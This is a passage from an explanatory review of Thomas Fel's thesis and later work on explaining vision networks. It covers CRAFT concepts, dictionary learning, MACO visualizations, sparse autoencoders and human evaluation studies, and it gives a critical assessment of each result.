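A concept may describe the activations well without affecting the decision. Many photographs of St Bernards contain grass, but a network may not need the grass to recognise the dog. CRAFT therefore multiplies the concept amounts by random masks, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network on them. It then gives each concept a total Sobol index, as Fel's earlier method did for the cells of an image.

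The last step locates each concept in an image. For an image with activations $a$, CRAFT keeps $V$ fixed and finds the amounts $u \ge 0$ that best reproduce $a$. A gradient heatmap requires the rate at which $u$ changes with each pixel, but $u$ is the solution of an optimisation problem, with no simple formula to differentiate. CRAFT gets around this by implicit differentiation. At the solution, a set of equations $F(u,a) = 0$ holds, and it must still hold after a small change in $a$, so

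$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

With a single concept $v$, the equation is $u\|v\|^2 - a \cdot v = 0$, so the rate of change of $u$ with respect to $a$ is $v/\|v\|^2$. Multiplying this by the network's ordinary gradients gives a heatmap for each concept. Black-box methods don't need the gradient, because CRAFT can solve for $u$ again on each altered image.

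Computing the best factorization exactly is impractical, and the solution may not be unique, so two runs could produce different concepts. Fel reports little variation between runs but has no guarantee of it.

### Did concepts help people?

Fel and colleagues repeated the prediction test with new participants, 22 to 32 per condition, and compared them with the groups from the earlier study. One group saw CRAFT's concepts with the heatmaps that locate them, another saw CRAFT's concepts without the heatmaps, and a third saw concepts from ACE. The table gives their Utility scores.

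| Explanation | Husky/wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

On the huskies and wolves, people who trained with CRAFT predicted about 94% of the model's answers, compared with 82% for Grad-CAM. On the leaves, CRAFT beat the best heatmap by only about one percentage point. On the foxes, the ImageNet case, CRAFT did not help. People who trained with it predicted about 52% of the answers, while those who trained without explanations predicted 60%.

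Fel writes that CRAFT "significantly addresses the issues raised in Chapter 2", but the main issue was the fox scenario, where heatmaps failed. If they failed because they didn't show what the model detected, concepts should have helped. Instead, CRAFT's largest gain came on the huskies, where heatmaps already worked well. Perhaps CRAFT found the wrong concepts for the foxes, or the model's mistakes there followed no learnable rule. The experiment doesn't show which, and Fel and colleagues say only that the scenario needs more work.

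They also tested the recursion with 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning. In one task, volunteers looked for the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept. When the four shared a sub-concept instead, accuracy rose from 70% to 75% among the experts and from 61% to 67% among the others. Only the second increase was statistically significant. In another task, volunteers chose whether a crop fitted better with images from the sub-concept or from the broader concept. Both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. The sub-concepts therefore look more coherent, but neither task tested whether they help people predict the model's behavior.

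To check the importance scores, the researchers removed concepts from the activations in order of importance and tracked the model's output, as the Deletion test does with pixels. On 100,000 ImageNet images, the output fell faster when they ranked concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV, the gradient-based score of Kim and colleagues. When they ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, the concepts it found mostly grouped crops by colour, so CRAFT's results depend on what the network has learned.

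### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

CRAFT and ACE look like different techniques, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that both solve the same problem. Each approximates the activations $A$ by $UV^{\top}$, which mathematicians call dictionary learning, with $V$ as the dictionary. The methods differ in the constraints they impose:

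- K-means clustering, which ACE uses, allows each activation only one concept.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be at right angles to each other.
- NMF requires every entry of $U$ and $V$ to be zero or more.
- A sparse autoencoder computes $U$ with a neural network and limits how many concepts each activation can use.

The three activations above show why the constraint matters. With two clusters, K-means groups (0,3,0) with (2,3,2) and replaces both with their average, (1,3,1), because it cannot represent a crop that contains two concepts. PCA reproduces all three activations exactly, but its directions mix the two concepts, and one direction subtracts one concept from the other. PCA can also miss a feature that hardly varies, such as a dog's head that appears in every picture of a dog.

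Fel and colleagues compared K-means, PCA and NMF on ten ImageNet classes. These are the results for the layer before the output of a ResNet-50. Lower numbers are better, except for the share of zeros in $U$.

| Measure | K-means | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Share of zeros in $U$ | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Change in concepts between subsets of the data | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
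| Distance between real and rebuilt distributions | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Distance of rebuilt activations from the nearest real one | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

NMF is a reasonable compromise because it reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA and its concepts are much more stable. But these measures don't assess whether people can understand the concepts. Fel says he deliberately set that question aside in this part of the work. The evidence that people can understand NMF's concepts comes from examples and the human studies. Fel trained a sparse autoencoder only for a visual comparison, and sparse autoencoders came into wider use in later research.

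### Which concepts matter?

The same paper treats measuring a concept's importance as a form of attribution, with concepts in place of pixels. In this view, TCAV applies Saliency to concepts, and CRAFT's score applies the Sobol method to them. Fel and colleagues adapted seven more attribution methods in the same way.

For the layer just before the output, they could also prove which methods are best. There the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, so each concept makes its own separate contribution. If $w$ holds the output weights and $b$ is a constant, then

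$$y = b + \sum_i c_i, \qquad c_i = u_i\,(v_i \cdot w).$$

The third crop has concept amounts (2,3,2), with output weights (1,−1,0) and $b = 0$. The first concept contributes 2 and the second −3, for a score of −1. The Deletion test for concepts sets one amount $u_i$ to zero at a time. Because the contributions add up, removing the largest first gives the lowest possible score at every step. Any method that ranks concepts by their contribution $c_i$ is therefore optimal for Deletion and, by the same reasoning, for Insertion. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE all do so. They are also optimal for μFidelity, which requires importance scores that increase linearly with $c_i$.

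The Sobol index is not on this list because it depends on the square of each contribution and so ignores its sign. In the example, it gives the first concept 4/13 and the second 9/13. Removing concepts in order of Sobol index would start with the second and raise the score from −1 to 2. Fel therefore switches from Sobol indices to Integrated Gradients for the rest of the chapter.

The proof assumes that the step from the chosen layer to the class score is linear, and it defines removing a concept as setting its amount to zero. It applies to the activations rebuilt from the concepts, not to the original ones. NMF's reconstruction error on the ResNet-50 was 0.57, so the part of the activations that the concepts leave out may also affect the decision.

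The last layer of the ResNet-50 also did best in tests at different depths, both for extracting concepts and for scoring them. This seems to conflict with CRAFT's recursion, which goes back to earlier layers because the last ones blend features. But a layer can score well on these tests and still produce concepts that are hard to understand.

Fel and colleagues used importance scores for individual images to group the images by the concepts that mattered most to their classification. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When a pile of round yellow objects mattered most, the model was right only 40% of the time. The analysis also suggested that the model mistook an orange for a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof for a lemon because of its wedge shape.

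### Drawing a concept with MACO

Crops are an imperfect way to show a concept, because a crop of a dog's face contains eyes, fur and a nose, and a viewer may pick the wrong one. Feature visualization optimises an image instead, but without constraints the result is usually noise. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues got clearer images by describing each image as a sum of waves, its Fourier spectrum, and boosting the low-frequency ones. This worked for older networks such as VGG, but fine-grained noise returned on deeper ones. Other researchers used image generators to keep the results realistic, which makes it hard to tell what comes from the generator and what comes from the network under study.

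Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, proposed a simpler constraint, which they call MACO. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, or strength, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. Experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over natural images and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

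$$\varphi^\star = \arg\max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\mathcal{L}\left(\tau\left(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\right)\right)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $\tau$ adds noise and takes a random crop, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how strongly the result activates the target. Noise can't dominate the image, because the fine waves never become stronger than in an average photograph. MACO also adds up the gradients during the optimisation to make a transparency mask, which fades out the parts of the image that mattered least.

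Fel and colleagues compared MACO with Olah's method on three large networks. MACO's images were closer to natural photographs of the same class, and other networks recognised them more often. VGG16, for example, correctly classified 90% of the images MACO made for a ResNet, compared with 20% for Olah's method. Since MACO takes its magnitudes from natural images, some of the gain in realism is built in.

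An experiment with human participants offers more direct evidence. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose which one would activate a particular output of the network more strongly. Some participants also saw feature visualizations for that output, while a control group did not. Among the 174 people in the final analysis, MACO without the transparency mask raised the odds of a correct answer to about 2.5 times those of the control group. With the mask, the odds roughly doubled. Olah's method did not raise the odds significantly.

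However, every output in the experiment stood for a familiar class, such as "peacock" or "hot dog". Someone who recognised a peacock in the visualization could choose the copy in which the peacock was still visible, without learning how the network detects peacocks. Comparison with a group that saw only the class name would have shown how much the visualizations added. Fel suggests repeating the test with concepts from CRAFT, which would be closer to how he uses MACO.

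### Can feature visualizations mislead?

A visualization is an artificial image, and it may not reflect how the network handles real ones. Judy Borowski and colleagues (2021) found that real images helped people understand a network more than feature visualizations did. Fel accepts the criticism and attributes the result to earlier visualizations looking unrealistic and researchers using them on their own. He presents MACO as a first step towards more realistic visualizations, and recommends showing visualizations alongside concepts and crops. He also argues that visualizations can guard against confirmation bias, because people who see only crops tend to find what they expect in them.

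This is only a partial answer. Fel's experiment had no group that saw real images, so it cannot show whether MACO closes the gap that Borowski and colleagues found. He also concedes that a realistic image may be a poor explanation. If a network relies on an unnatural pattern, a faithful visualization may have to look unnatural, and MACO's constraint could hide the pattern. When Fel and colleagues removed the random crops and noise from MACO, its images looked less like natural photographs but activated the target class more than twice as strongly, which suggests a trade-off between realism and activation.

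Fel combines the three methods in Lens, a website that covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes for a ResNet-50. For each class, it shows the ten most important concepts that CRAFT found, in order, with a MACO image for each. Clicking on an image brings up the crops where the concept is strongest. Lens shows that the methods work together at this scale, but Fel did not test whether people who use it understand the ResNet-50 any better.

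### The white railway signals

Fel also returned to the railway signals with these methods. The FRSign images come from 393 video sequences filmed from trains and show six types of signal. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so Fel kept each whole sequence in either the training set or the test set. His ResNet-50 reached 92% accuracy on the test set, but its heatmaps had not marked the lamps for white signals, as they had for the other signals he examined.

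He first tried feature visualization, using the older Fourier method. The images for red, yellow and violet made sense. The one for white was hard to interpret, though it led him to suspect that the model was using the outline of the light.

For red and orange signals, CRAFT added little to the heatmaps, because the main concepts were again the lamps. It gave a more specific answer for white signals, where the most important concept appeared to be a shearing effect at the borders of the image. The model may recognise white signals partly by a flaw in the pictures, which would be a serious problem in a train. Fel says this confirms his earlier suspicion, but the outline of a light is not obviously the same thing as the border of a photograph.

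He then looked at less important concepts for the other signals and found some that also contributed to the scores for orange, red, yellow and violet. He calls these "support concepts" and suggests that some may be shortcuts. A heatmap that highlights only the most important regions could hide them, so a model might appear to rely only on the lamp when it also relies on something in the background.

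Fel introduces support concepts as a hypothesis for future work, yet concludes that his analysis "confirms" their critical role in the model's performance. He never tested that role, though he could have removed each support concept from the activations and measured the loss in accuracy, or cropped the borders off the white signals to see whether the model still recognised them.

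## Which problems does the thesis leave open, and what has later work found?

In the last chapter of the thesis, Fel says he is somewhat reluctant to forecast and offers four remarks instead. He recommends building on older fields, warns against oversimplifying networks, connects explanation with the complexity of what a network has learned, and asks how much of it people can understand.

### Building on older fields

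Explainability is young and has few agreed benchmarks, so Fel would rather adapt established mathematics than invent new methods. One source is global sensitivity analysis, from which he took the Sobol indices. Researchers there have spent more than thirty years ranking a system's inputs by influence, and they also have tools for inputs that depend on one another. Another is dictionary learning, the common basis of the concept methods in chapter 4. Its general form is

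$$\mathcal{R}(x) = \min_{u, V}\ \|x - uV\|_p + \lambda\,\Omega(u).$$

As before, $V$ holds the concepts and $u$ gives their amounts in an activation $x$. The second term penalises combinations of amounts that the researcher considers implausible. If $\Omega$ counts the non-zero amounts, for example, the method explains each activation with few concepts. A hierarchical $\Omega$ could allow "beak" only where "bird" is also present.

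Fel also wanted to explain models other than classifiers. He ran CRAFT on ResNet-50s trained for different tasks and compared the concepts it found for St Bernards. In the classifier, the concepts centred on the dog's head and spots. In a network that draws boxes around objects, the legs mattered too, perhaps because they help place the edges of the box. In CLIP, which learns to match images with text, the dog-head concept also responded to human heads.

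Since the thesis, Fel has worked mostly on dictionary learning, often applying it to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. Sensitivity analysis has been a much smaller part of his work.

### More concepts than neurons

Fel uses the term "dimensionality reduction disease" for the habit of explaining a network by compressing its activations into a few dimensions or summarising its decisions with a linear model. He accepts this as a first step but fears that it hides more than it clarifies. He compares a network's features to a tangled ball of yarn, and argues that separating them takes more dimensions, not fewer. His example is Lens, which has 10,000 concepts from a layer of 2,048 units.

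That count is misleading because it adds together the concepts found for each class. For any one class, CRAFT compresses the 2,048 units into 25 concepts. If grass matters for fifty breeds of dog, it may be counted fifty times.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit Fel's proposal better, because they learn one large dictionary for all classes. They also train on small batches of data, which makes them practical for millions of images. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from several vision models. The SAEs reconstructed these activations better than older methods did when both used equally few concepts. But when the team retrained an SAE on the same data with a different random seed, it often learned different concepts.

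To measure this, the team paired each concept from one run with a concept from another, chose the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and averaged the cosine similarities. A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are identical. These are the results for DINOv2 with 2,000 concepts:

| Method | Variation reconstructed | Stability | Distance of concepts from real activations |
|---|---|---|---|
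| Standard SAE | 84% | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 90% | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89% | 0.927 | 0.060 |

A TopK SAE keeps only the few largest concept amounts for each activation. Fel and colleagues interpret its score of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts survive retraining and half are new. Every concept shifting by 60 degrees could also produce the same average. Either way, a concept named in an explanation from one run may have no counterpart in the next. The two NMF variants, which are related to the method in CRAFT, are far more stable but lose much more of the information in the activations.

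The team's remedy, the archetypal SAE, requires each concept to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations is impractical, so they first summarise the data as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. The relaxed version allows a small correction $\Lambda$, and the strict version sets it to zero. As the table shows, the relaxed version is nearly as stable as NMF and reconstructs about as much as the TopK SAE.

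Some of this stability may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, each concept starts as one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres in the same order start with the same dictionary. Ordinary SAEs start with random dictionaries.

Stable concepts can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues built twelve sets of collages to test them. Each collage combined four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and the test was whether any single concept indicated the presence of each object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% with the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% with the TopK SAE. If the objects appear equally often, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the list, so the TopK result is poor and the improvement is larger than it looks.

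In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an archetypal SAE to extract 32,000 concepts from DINOv2's 768-dimensional activations. Some of the most important concepts for recognising rabbits, foxes and cats were ones they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which activate everywhere except on the animal, but only when the animal is in the picture. A heatmap of such a concept highlights the background, so a viewer could easily conclude that the model relies on grass when it is responding to the rabbit. Showing where a concept activates can therefore mislead people about what the concept means.

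### Is a concept a direction?

The thesis treats a concept as a direction in activation space, so moving further along that direction should mean more of the concept. Fel questioned this in a 2025 prize talk at GRETSI, a French signal-processing conference. According to a listener's notes, *Rethinking deep vision interpretability*, he said that steering, or pushing an activation along a concept's direction, changes the output as expected at first but fails at some point.

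Fel and colleagues give a possible reason in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. A concept may be a landmark in activation space, in which case steering toward it would help only until the activation reaches it. Suppose "rabbit" sits at 3 on a line and an activation starts at 1. A push of 2 lands on the concept, but a push of 5 moves the activation to 6, further from "rabbit" than it started.

They call their broader proposal the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image by a vector, called a token. The hypothesis is that a token is a sum of several mixtures, such as one that is 70% rabbit and 30% cat and another that is 90% left and 10% right. The percentages in each mixture add up to 100, so the token stays within a bounded region whose corners are the landmarks. As support, they point out that each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors,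 with weights that add up to 1, and that the layer adds the transformed outputs of its heads together.

Their experimental evidence is weaker, and they call it preliminary. Straight lines between two tokens soon left the region where real activations lie, while paths through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it. But those paths go from one real activation to the next, so they stay close almost by construction. The team also reconstructed an image's tokens from only ten landmarks with less error than an SAE, but the landmarks came from that same image, while the SAE's dictionary had to cover all of ImageNet.

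If the hypothesis is true, it creates a problem for any method that analyzes a single layer, as CRAFT's basic procedure does. Fel and colleagues prove that the same set of activations can generally arise from different sets of landmarks. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions and also of three line segments, so the hexagon alone is not enough to determine which shapes produced it. They suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to narrow down the possibilities.

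The failure of steering does not by itself refute the idea of directions. A network learns from activations of limited size, so an extreme push could break it even if the concept were a straight line within the normal range. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an article Fel co-wrote at the interpretability company Goodfire, where he now works, describes a small experiment that avoids this problem. The team trained a network to predict the next image of a simulated car in a valley and found that the activations for the car's positions formed a curve. When they moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two points on the curve, the image became garbled or the car jumped to another place. This is stronger evidence than the steering failure because both endpoints were valid activations,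 though the model was very simple.

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, therefore replaced single directions with blocks of directions. In the general formula above, $\Omega$ now counts the active blocks and leaves the amounts within each block free. A block of two directions can describe every point on a circle with two numbers. An ordinary SAE, whose amounts cannot be negative, has to cover the circle with several directions, each active on only part of it. The team tested this on artificial data made by adding points from known lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. Their three block methods recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This shows that the block methods work when their assumptions hold, as they did in this data, but it doesn't show that real networks satisfy those assumptions.

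The team also trained the block methods on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun report that they allowed up to 16 dimensions per block, but most concepts effectively used two to four. One block followed the parts of an arch from its base to its top. In SDXL, an image generator, moving within a block produced pretzels of different shapes. They conclude that most visual concepts have several dimensions. The number of dimensions in a block doesn't establish this alone, because a block could also hold several one-dimensional concepts that often occur together. The team does not expect blocks to suit every kind of model.

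Fel has not settled on one account of how features are arranged. In a February 2026 interview with Deborah Apsel Lang, *A Beautiful Puzzle*, he said that features are nearly at right angles to one another and resemble a Grassmannian frame, which spreads directions as far apart as possible. *Into the Rabbit Hull* had found that the dictionary for DINOv2 moved away from that arrangement during training, forming clusters of similar concepts and pairs pointing in opposite directions, such as white shirts and black shirts.

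Some of the difference may come from the archetypal SAE. In *Archetypal SAE*, the relaxed version's concepts for DINOv2 overlapped more than the TopK SAE's, with a coherence of 0.97 against 0.73. They also mainly occupied about 6 dimensions, compared with 142 for the TopK SAE. Requiring concepts to be averages of real activations may make them closer together, so their closeness is weak evidence about how DINOv2 itself arranges its features. Fel is an author of every study described here in this debate, so tests by other groups are especially valuable.

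### How complex is the algorithm a network learns?

Fel expects explanation to progress together with the theory of generalization, which concerns why networks work on data they were not trained on. The classical Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension measures how flexibly a family of models can fit data. In theory, greater flexibility brings a greater risk of memorising the training data, yet huge networks often generalize well. Fel suggests looking at the algorithm a network learns instead of the number of its parameters.

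His example is a network that receives two numbers and must output their absolute values. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU. Four units are enough for an exact solution, because

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

For $x = -3$ this gives 0 + 3. With three units, an exact solution is impossible. If two of them compute $|x_1|$, the remaining one might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which gives zero for every negative $x_2$. Fel trained both networks on 100,000 random points. The smaller one learned a convoluted approximation with large errors, while the larger one, with more parameters, learned the simple solution.

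Fel offers this as an intuition, not a proof. The smaller network failed because it could not represent the function. Going from three units to four therefore does not address the puzzle in deep learning, which is why networks with far more parameters than they need still generalize.

For a definition of simplicity, Fel turns to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Nobody can compute it in general. Leonid Levin's version also counts running time:

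$$K_{\text{Levin}}(x) = \min_p\,\{\ell(p) + \log T(p) : U(p) = x\},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$, $T(p)$ its running time and $U$ the computer that runs it. Suppose that one program has 100 bits and takes $2^{50}$ steps, while another has 120 bits and takes $2^{10}$. Kolmogorov's measure favours the first because it is shorter. With logarithms to base 2, Levin's favours the second, by 130 to 150. Fel asks whether training leads networks towards short programs, or towards a balance of length and speed.

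Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, took up the question in the month of his defence. They extracted 10,000 features from a ResNet-50 and gave each feature $z$ a complexity score:

$$K(z,x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathcal{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\left(f_\ell(x) \to z\right).$$

The term in the sum measures how well a linear probe, a simple predictor trained on the activations of layer $\ell$, can predict the feature. The later in the network a feature becomes predictable, the higher its score. Colours and lines were simple, while whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex.

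Complex features also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. After the first pass through the data, a feature's importance was only weakly related to its complexity, but by the end of training the network relied mainly on simple features. The most important 1% of features had also become simpler during training, meaning that probes could read them from earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to Levin's idea, as if the network were finding shorter ways to compute the features it uses most.

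The comparison is loose because the score measures how early a feature becomes readable, not the length of a program. The study also covers only one network and assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which the authors concede is clearly untrue early in training. Some of the apparent simplification could therefore come from already simple features becoming easier to read.

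In the interview with Lang, Fel cited newer evidence from Mozes Jacobs and others, who had compressed large vision models into small blocks that run repeatedly, with little loss of performance. Fel concludes that the models have low Kolmogorov complexity. Reusing the same weights does shorten a network's description, but one transformer block can still contain millions of weights, so the network can still be far too complex for a person to read.

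### What can people understand?

Fel ends by remarking that explaining a network means making it intelligible to people, who can handle only limited complexity. Another kind of intelligence might read the weights directly and find the effort strange. He thinks networks may have a simplicity that researchers have yet to discover, or they may be truly complex, in which case people will have to build their understanding gradually from simple concepts. He gives no example and proposes no experiment.

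By 2026 Fel had a more definite goal, and told Lang that success would mean turning a model's weights into a minimal description of its computation, compact enough for a researcher to inspect and criticise. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) have a different audience in mind in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*. Julien Colin led the study that tested heatmaps on people, and Thomas Serre supervised the thesis. The three argue that researchers have put almost all their effort into building and comparing methods, and little into finding out how understandable the models are. They think the only way to find out is to measure it, and that the people who matter are the independent evaluators who have to trust or certify a model, rather than experts who may see what they already expect.

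The newer concept studies are open to this criticism. *Archetypal SAE* assesses dictionaries with computed scores and illustrates them with striking examples, such as a concept that activates on barbers but not on their customers. The researchers named the concept "barber" themselves after looking at the images. A direct test would show newcomers a few of those images and ask them to predict where the concept will activate in others.
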